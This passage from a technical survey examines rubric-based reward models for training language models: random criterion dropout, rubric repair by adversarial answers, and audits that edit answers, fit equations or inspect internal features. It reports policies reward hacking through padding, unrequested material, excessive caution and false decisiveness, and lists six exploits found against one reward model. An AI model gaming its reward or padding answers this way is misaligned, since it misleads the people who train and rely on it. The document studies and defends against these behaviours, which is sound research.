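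$$e_{\text{easy}}-e_{\text{hard}}=\frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}$$

where r measures aversion to risk. Suppose β = 1, k = 0 and λ = 1.5. A worker with r = 8 puts 0.19 units of effort into the easier task and 0.14 into the harder one, and with r = 4 the split is 0.22 and 0.12. A worker who doesn't mind risk puts 0.5 into the easier task and nothing into the harder one, just as if both tasks paid half as much with certainty.

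A risk-averse worker demands higher pay to accept uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that a known rule is better unless the worker has private knowledge of the tasks, is sufficiently risk-averse, and works for an employer whose need for balance outweighs the worker's preference for the easier task. Their comparison covers only linear pay. A more complicated known rule could do better than the coin toss, although it would be hard to design and understand.

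This mechanism doesn't carry over to a policy, because reinforcement learning maximizes average reward and has no aversion to risk. If chance removes each criterion with probability f, the average of the weighted sum is only a smaller copy of the original:

$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\sum_k m_k w_k s_k\Big]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k s_k$$

where m_k is 1 if criterion k stays and 0 if it goes, w_k is its weight, and s_k is the judge's verdict. Any benefit from random criteria must come from something other than insurance. A developer can also write a nonlinear rule such as gating and publish it, which may remove the need for uncertainty.

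### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) nevertheless found that random criteria help. At each training step, the method does the following for every prompt:

1. It draws a random mask that removes a fraction f of the criteria but leaves at least three.
2. The judge checks each answer against the full rubric in one call.
3. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the answer meets.
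4. GRPO updates the policy, and the next step draws a new mask.

All answers to a prompt share one mask. With separate masks, two identical answers that meet three of six criteria could earn 1 and 0, if one mask kept the three they meet and the other kept the three they fail. GRPO would then favor one answer only because of its mask. With a shared mask, the program also divides every answer's score by the same total weight, which cancels when GRPO divides by the spread of the scores.

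The researchers trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics that averaged 27 to 30 criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each policy on benchmarks with different prompts and criteria (HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA). The stronger judge's score served as the gold score. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Overclaimed criteria are those the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects.

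| Subject and share dropped | Highest gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Overclaimed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medicine, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout made little difference to the highest score, but it reduced the losses that followed, though it did not prevent them. By step 600, the science policy had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who could track the gold score and stop training at the peak would gain much less from dropout.

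Almost every result comes from a single training run, and one of the few repeated runs did not reproduce the gain from dropout. The 4-billion-parameter medical policy averaged 23.2 without dropout and 26.2 with half the criteria dropped, but a second run with dropout averaged 23.1. The 2-point gain in medicine at 8 billion parameters could therefore be chance, though the 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

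Since dropout leaves the average reward unchanged apart from its scale, the paper looks for an explanation in the noise it adds. Let δ_ki be the difference between answer i's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict. If the mask treats each criterion independently, the variance it adds to the answer's advantage, before GRPO divides by the spread, is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{ki}^2$$

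Suppose an answer leads its group by 10 points. With f = 0.5, its average lead is 5 points. The lead typically varies by 5 points if it comes from one criterion worth 10, but by only 1.6 points if it comes from ten criteria worth 1 each. The extra noise could slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. The paper offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It would be consistent with the continued decline, because noise can delay learning without changing its direction.

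The method applies the same noise to essential criteria as to trivial ones. It would leave a rubric of three attributes intact, but it could drop an essential criterion from a longer one. In the ibuprofen example, dropping correctness would give the dangerous answer a score of 10 and the two sound answers 5.6 and 6.8, so that training step would push the policy toward dangerous advice. The paper suggests exempting criteria that must always count, but does not test this.

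### Dropping overlapping criteria together

Independent dropout works poorly when a rubric repeats itself. Suppose r criteria express the same requirement and always receive the same verdict. The requirement stops affecting the reward only if all r of them go. Block dropout puts such criteria in one block and removes or keeps them together:

$$P(\text{requirement removed})=\begin{cases} f^{\,r} & \text{independent dropout}\\ f & \text{block dropout}\end{cases}$$

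With f = 0.5 and three copies, the probability is 12.5% under independent dropout and 50% under block dropout. The training rubrics did contain such repetition. For example, the rubric for a question about the usual age of children with a certain elbow injury had three criteria about the injury becoming rare after age five. In a sample of science answers, independently dropping half the criteria reduced the variation in reward by only about 20%.

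Before training, a program groups criteria that are similar enough in meaning, even if their wording differs. The researchers chose a cautious similarity threshold because a slightly lower one often grouped criteria that shared a topic but set different requirements. Repeating a requirement also gives it extra weight, as in the splitting bias, whenever the group containing the repeats is kept.

Across two subjects and three model sizes, block dropout raised the later gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout. The 2.8-point gain is the least reliable, because it comes from comparing a block-dropout run that averaged 25.9 with a weak repeat run of independent dropout at 23.1. In the other pair of runs with the same settings, independent dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

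### Adding criteria during training

Dropout can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. OnlineRubrics, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced in October 2025, writes new criteria as the policy changes. At each step, the current policy and a comparison policy (the starting model or the policy from the previous step) each generate eight answers to a prompt. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric ignores, and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the original rubric, and the policy trains on the combined list.

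For example, a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide may give full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, even if it adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing that answer with one that leaves out the remark can expose the padding.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a limit on the error in the training update. If g_U is the update under the true criteria and g_R the update under the rubric, then

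$$\|g_U-g_R\|\le C\,\|w_I\|_1$$

where C depends on the policy and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding missing criteria lowers the limit, provided that the new criteria and their weights are right. A mistaken criterion would introduce an error of its own.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with human-written rubrics alone won 46.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. It won 55.0% when the rubrics also included criteria drawn from comparing its answers with those of the previous step's policy. Comparing answers seems to matter, since the win rate was 48.1% when the new criteria came from single answers and 44.4% when every rubric received the same fixed set of general requirements. However, much of the raw improvement may reflect longer answers. After adjustment for length, the win rate was 28.2% before training, 28.0% with the human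 rubrics and 30.4% with the criteria added from comparisons.

### Strengthening criteria before training

A developer can also improve the rubric first and then leave it fixed. *Chasing the Tail* concentrates on the best answers, because optimization makes them far more common. Suppose the proxy reward u of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and so is their true reward. Let t(u) be the true reward of an answer with proxy reward u. After ideal training with a KL penalty of strength β, the average true reward is

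$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

With β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's output comes from the 10% of original answers with the highest proxy reward. Mistakes in ranking these answers therefore do much more damage than mistakes in ranking poor ones. But the calculation leaves out shortcuts such as padding, because it assumes that equally good answers always get the same proxy reward.

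One method refines a rubric by scoring answers from strong models, taking the top two, and asking GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them. It turns the differences into new or more precise criteria, then repeats the process. On pairs of good answers, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences 40.3% of the time before refinement and up to 49.2% after, with ties counted as errors. In medical training, the policy's win rate against a stronger model was 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of answers. During longer training, reward hacking began later with the refined rubrics but still appeared.

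*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests rubrics for weaknesses directly. In its method, one language model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion but fail the task. For instance, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would pass one that places Paris in Asia. The attack counts if the answer gets full marks and a separate judge, who can't see the rubric, confirms a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

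Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics chose the better answer 77.1% of the time, versus 70.1% for the initial rubrics and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Describing possible defects without writing the bad answers gave 71.7%. After GRPO training, the repaired rubrics also produced the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. Some margins were small, and the researchers did not track a gold score during training, so the evidence that the method prevents reward hacking is indirect. A prompted attacker may also miss tricks that a policy would find over hundreds of training steps.

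### The cost to the auditor

Random dropout makes auditing only slightly harder. The list of criteria stays public and fixed, and only the random choice of which ones count varies, as in the pay scheme with the coin toss. The program derives each mask from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so an auditor with the training records can reconstruct it. The judge also checks every criterion, so the full score remains available. With block dropout, the auditor also has to inspect how the criteria are grouped.

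OnlineRubrics is much harder to audit. The general training set had 1,500 prompts and 15,528 human-written criteria. Adding about eight criteria per prompt in each of three passes would produce some 36,000 more, each with a weight that no person had approved. A rising reward is also harder to interpret when the criteria change from step to step.

The methods that revise the rubric before training leave a fixed list that people can review in advance. Reviewing the sharpened criteria may take expertise. One, for example, requires a medical answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm a diagnosis. RubricArmor's lists stay short, growing from an average of 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench. Its record of attacks and accepted repairs also gives the auditor bad answers to test the rubric on. The auditor still has to check the repairs, because a mistake by the judge that confirms the defects can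 become a criterion.

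## What an auditor can check in each design

An audit of a reward model should establish which qualities it rewards, how much it rewards each one, why one answer scored higher than another, and how a policy could raise its score without improving its answers. Decomposed and holistic models require different checks.

| Question | Weighted sum over a rubric | Bradley–Terry model or single rating |
|---|---|---|
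| Which qualities earn reward? | Read the criteria | Infer them from edited answers, fitted equations, internal features or extreme scores |
| How much does each one earn? | Read the weights and vary them | Estimate it from edits or a fitted equation |
| Why did one answer beat another? | Compare the scores criterion by criterion | Propose a reason and test it by editing both answers |
| What could a policy gain cheaply? | Edit answers and re-score them | Edit answers and re-score them |

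### Reading and re-scoring a rubric

An auditor can find faults in a rubric before any training by reading its criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* classifies 11.3% of the criteria in its medical rubrics as duplicates, 7.2% as concerning formatting, 2.6% as giving credit for needless tests, and only 13.5% as critical. An auditor can also look for what a rubric lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues needed only the text of the criteria and their weights to find that about 90% of rubric weight rewarded additions.

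An auditor can't tell from a criterion's text how the judge applies it. To find out, the auditor has experts or a stronger judge re-mark every criterion on a sample of answers, then counts the disagreements in each direction. One judge that Mahmoud and colleagues considered, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed with their panel on 62% of medical criteria. It wrongly accepted 37.1% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 1.0%, so nearly all its mistakes favoured the policy.

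The sample should include answers from late in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Doubao-lite, a judge from the same family as the one that supplied the training reward. Criteria that Doubao-lite accepted but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected made up 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria on the untrained model's answers, and 44 to 46% on answers from policies trained with a weighted sum.

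A clearly worded criterion can also work badly in practice. The same researchers tested the criterion they had added to keep answers in scope and suited to the user. They edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how often the training judge marked the criterion as unmet.

| Version of the answer | Marked as unmet |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
| Paraphrased | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
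| Mildly inappropriate recommendation added | 80.5% |
| Terms from the rubric added | 81.7% |

The judge seems to have reacted to added text of either kind and hardly at all to missing advice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then reviewed a sample of the failures and rated 52.0% of those on the original answers as unwarranted. Each verdict on a criterion is still a small holistic judgment by an opaque model, so a clear rubric shows an auditor the standard but not how the model applied it.

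### Varying the weights

Separate scores let an auditor run a weight sensitivity analysis with little computation. The auditor changes the weights, recomputes the totals from the existing scores, and notes which rankings change. With implicit aggregation, the judge would have to score every answer again.

Suppose the auditor changes the weight of one attribute and rescales the others so that all the weights still add up to one. One answer leads another by d points on that attribute and by D points on the weighted average of the others. If d and D have opposite signs, the answers tie when the attribute's weight is

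$$w^*=\frac{D}{D-d}$$

In the ibuprofen example, answer B leads the dangerous answer, C, by 4 points on correctness and trails it by 3.2 on the other two attributes. The two answers tie when correctness has a weight of 3.2/(3.2 + 4), or 0.44. The same calculation for A and B gives 0.55. B ranks first only when the weight of correctness is between 0.44 and 0.55, and C ranks first below that range. The original weight of 0.5 is within 0.06 of the lower limit. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues on choosing a flat, changing the yardstick for the weighting questions moved one average weight by that much.

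Agreeing on the criteria's order of importance wouldn't determine the ranking either. In every row below, correctness has at least as much weight as coverage, and coverage has at least as much as clarity, but each row has a different winner.

| Weights (correctness, coverage, clarity) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 6.5 | 8 | 7 |
| One third each | 7 | 7 | 8 |

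Most prompts may be less delicate. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgment and choice, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) note that many decisions barely change when people misjudge what they want, which also makes such errors hard to detect. Running the check over thousands of prompts would show an auditor which ones deserve a closer look.

A reward with stable rankings can still be unsafe to optimize. The check covers only the sampled answers, and an attribute's effective weight can change as the policy's answers change. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for instance, revising the weights didn't make the trained policy's answers more appropriate.

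### Editing answers to see what pays

An auditor can check a reward more directly by editing answers in ways a policy might learn and seeing whether the reward rises. Before training, the same researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and re-scored them under several rewards. The table gives the average change in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric | One holistic score |
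|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase should not change the score, so differences of about a point mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming an item clearly raised the score (interval 5.9 to 8.7 points), while deleting the key advice barely lowered it. If the two effects are additive, a policy that did both would gain about 6.4 points. Recommending a needless test did not lower the score because no criterion forbade it.

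Grouping the criteria or scoring them holistically removed most of the points gained by naming an item. But deleting the key advice did not lower any of the four rewards by more than 2.2 points. Perhaps many answers had earned little credit for that advice, or repeated it elsewhere. Either way, changing how the scores combine did not fix this small penalty for leaving out key advice.

The researchers repeated the test in other subjects and added an edit that inserted correct, relevant material no criterion required. The table shows the results under the weighted sum alongside the change in appropriateness after training.

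| Subject | Name an item | Add unrequested material | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

The edits raised the reward most in medicine, where training did the most harm. But they would have given a false alarm about writing, where adding material raised the reward considerably and the trained policy's answers still became more appropriate. The test shows which edits would raise the reward, but it doesn't show what the policy will learn. It also covers only the tricks that someone thought to try.

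### Testing explanations of a holistic score

The edit test needs only a final score, so it works equally well on a Bradley–Terry model. Fein and colleagues tested hedging this way. They chose the features in advance, though, and a holistic model provides no list of features to start from.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose the features. It reads two answers and suggests features that could explain why the reward model scored one higher, such as "breaks the solution into ordered steps". Another model then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A feature passes if adding it raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. The researchers then train the first model further on features that pass, paired with ones that don't.

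They tested proposed explanations of three reward models on 300 new pairs of answers per model. The last column shows how often these explanations were enough to predict which answer the model scored higher.

| Source of the reasons | Passed both edits | Predicted the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| Trained explainers | 38–48% | 82–92% |

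Even the best explanations passed both edits less than half the time, although they usually predicted the reward model's choice. A reason can predict the choice because it correlates with what the reward model responds to. The editing may also have caused some failures, since a rewrite can change the tone or introduce a mistake.

The method is still useful for finding possible exploits. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six:

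- padding the answer
- using more formal or technical language
- repeating details from the user's message
- mentioning related uses or topics that the user didn't ask about
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise-looking ranges of uncertainty

A single test for overconfidence could easily miss the last two, because one makes an answer firmer and the other makes it look more cautious.

The researchers then retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer contained one of these features. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such exploits, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so finding the six exploits accounted for only about 2.5 points of the gain.

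### Fitting an equation to the scores

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with human experts, who can give an overall judgment without being able to say how they reached it. Slovic and colleagues describe an argument by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, supported by six experiments, that people are unaware of what influences their judgments. An alternative to asking the experts is policy capturing, where "policy" means a person's way of weighing information. Like Dawes's bootstrapping, it fits a weighted sum to many overall judgments, but the aim is to describe the judge, not to replace one. For a reward model, the equation is

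$$r(x,y)\approx b_0+\sum_j b_j\,a_j(x,y)$$

where a_j is an answer's score on attribute j, which people or another model must supply, and b_j is the fitted weight.

An auditor can judge how well the equation describes the scores by the share of their variation it explains. That share can be low. For example, the DeepSeek judge's part-scores explained little of the variation in its overall verdicts. Correlated attributes also make the individual weights unreliable.

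A high share can be misleading too. Suppose a certain phrase adds b points to the reward but occurs in only a fraction p of ordinary answers. If it is unrelated to the listed attributes, leaving it out of the equation loses this share of the variance:

$$\frac{b^2\,p(1-p)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

If a phrase adds 3 points to the reward, occurs once in a thousand answers, and the rewards have a variance of 1, the phrase accounts for 0.9% of that variance. An equation that omits the phrase could therefore explain 99% of the variance. But a policy that learned to use the phrase could gain three standard deviations of reward on every prompt. The phrase would be just as rare in a larger sample of ordinary answers, so the auditor also needs answers from policies trained against the reward model.

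### Finding features inside the model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the policy's behaviour and need no access to the reward model that trained it. Under the usual RLHF objective, the ideal trained policy π_E is related to the original policy π_0 by

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Answers that training made more common must therefore have earned more reward than others to the same prompt.

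To estimate that reward, the researchers give a new network one answer from the trained policy and four from the original, and train it to pick out the first. The probability that it assigns to answer i is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4}e^{R_j}}$$

where R_i is the network's score for the answer. An answer with a score of 2 among four with scores of 0, for example, gets a probability of 65%.

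A sparse autoencoder then breaks the score into parts. It is a second network that rewrites the activations behind the score as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Because the last step from activations to score is a weighted sum, the reward becomes a scorecard:

$$\hat R(x,y)=\sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)+c$$

where f_i is how strongly feature i is active, ω_i is the reward it adds per unit, and c is a constant. This has the same form as a rubric reward, but the features have no names until someone interprets them. Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the 100 passages that activated each suspect feature most.

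To identify the suspect features, they collect known examples of reward hacking and compute

$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

H̄_i is the feature's average contribution to the reward on those examples, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary answers. The method flags features that raise the reward on the hacked examples and whose H_i is above 2. In a policy that had learned to write long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding.

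The table shows how well the flagged features detected hacked answers. Each figure is the probability that a hacked answer scores higher on the measure than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Type of reward hacking | Proxy reward | Simple rule, such as length | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization in a synthetic test | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
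| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. ArmoRM had the lowest correlation, possibly because its weights change with the prompt.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only after training and needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hacking it is meant to find. It can therefore explain and detect a known problem better than it can discover a new one. The reconstruction also describes what this policy learned, so it may omit a weakness in the reward model that another policy would exploit.

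### Searching for the highest and lowest scores

An auditor can search for answers with extreme scores instead of sampling answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to test ten open reward models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, as the answer.

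One reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of words such as "love" and "wonder". Another from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama, scored "freedom" highest. More seriously, the Llama-based model's second-lowest-scoring token was "homosexuals", among fragments of computer code, and the Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens included "blacks", near words for murderers and rapists. The researchers suggest that the models learned to penalize terms for minority groups because those terms appear unusually often in the rejected, unsafe answers in the training data.

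Common words also tended to score higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, eight of the ten models showed this pattern even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. A list of intended attributes would probably not have included word frequency.

A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced some of the differences to the language models the reward models were built from. Across 54 prompts, Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement more than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. The difference remained when both were trained on the same preference data with the same procedure, so an auditor who read every comparison in that data would miss it. A prompted judge that applies a rubric could inherit similar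 leanings from its own pretraining.

The search is exhaustive only for one-token answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so Christian and colleagues searched longer answers with an optimization method that doesn't check every possibility. The scores for one-word replies to questions about values are also weak evidence of how the model would score a page of medical advice.

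### Monitoring during training

Because a policy keeps producing new kinds of answers, an auditor has to repeat the checks during training. The simplest method is to look for a growing gap between the training reward and a stronger judge's scores. With a rubric, the gap also shows which criteria the training judge credits wrongly. With a holistic model, the stronger judge can show that quality is falling but doesn't locate the fault unless the auditor asks it about separate attributes.

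It helps if the second judge comes from a different model family. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers, but by only 8.2 points when the scorer was Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. The second judge should also compare some answers without the rubric, since it would otherwise repeat the rubric's omissions.

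Strong judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i)-\ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i,C_i)\Big]$$

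Here N is the number of prompts, K is the number of answers to each, o_ij is answer j to prompt x_i, C_i is the rubric, and ℓ is the average log probability per token. If tokens typically have a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. A gap near zero means the policy answers much as it would if given the rubric.

In each of the four main training runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score over time was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two measures that both rise for much of a run can easily correlate this highly, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, then levelled off or reversed. The training reward kept rising until the end or nearly so, so it didn't indicate when to stop. The same pattern appeared with larger policies.

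The measure needs a written rubric, so auditors can't use it on an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It also can't detect a fault in the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original medical model to the trained one.

### Whether attribute scores help people find flaws

Separate scores could help people find flaws faster by showing which criterion an answer failed. They could also mislead people, for example if a halo effect gave a wrong answer a high score for correctness. The experiments above don't settle which effect is larger. He and colleagues tested their explanations by re-scoring edited answers and asking a language model to grade the explanations, and Beigi and colleagues measured automatic detection. Neither team measured how quickly people found flaws or how many they found.

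Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in a set of answers and giving some auditors attribute scores and others a single overall score. They would then compare the two groups on time taken, errors missed and sound answers rejected. Some attribute scores would have to be wrong, because an auditor who trusts a mistaken correctness score might check the facts less carefully than one who sees only an overall score.
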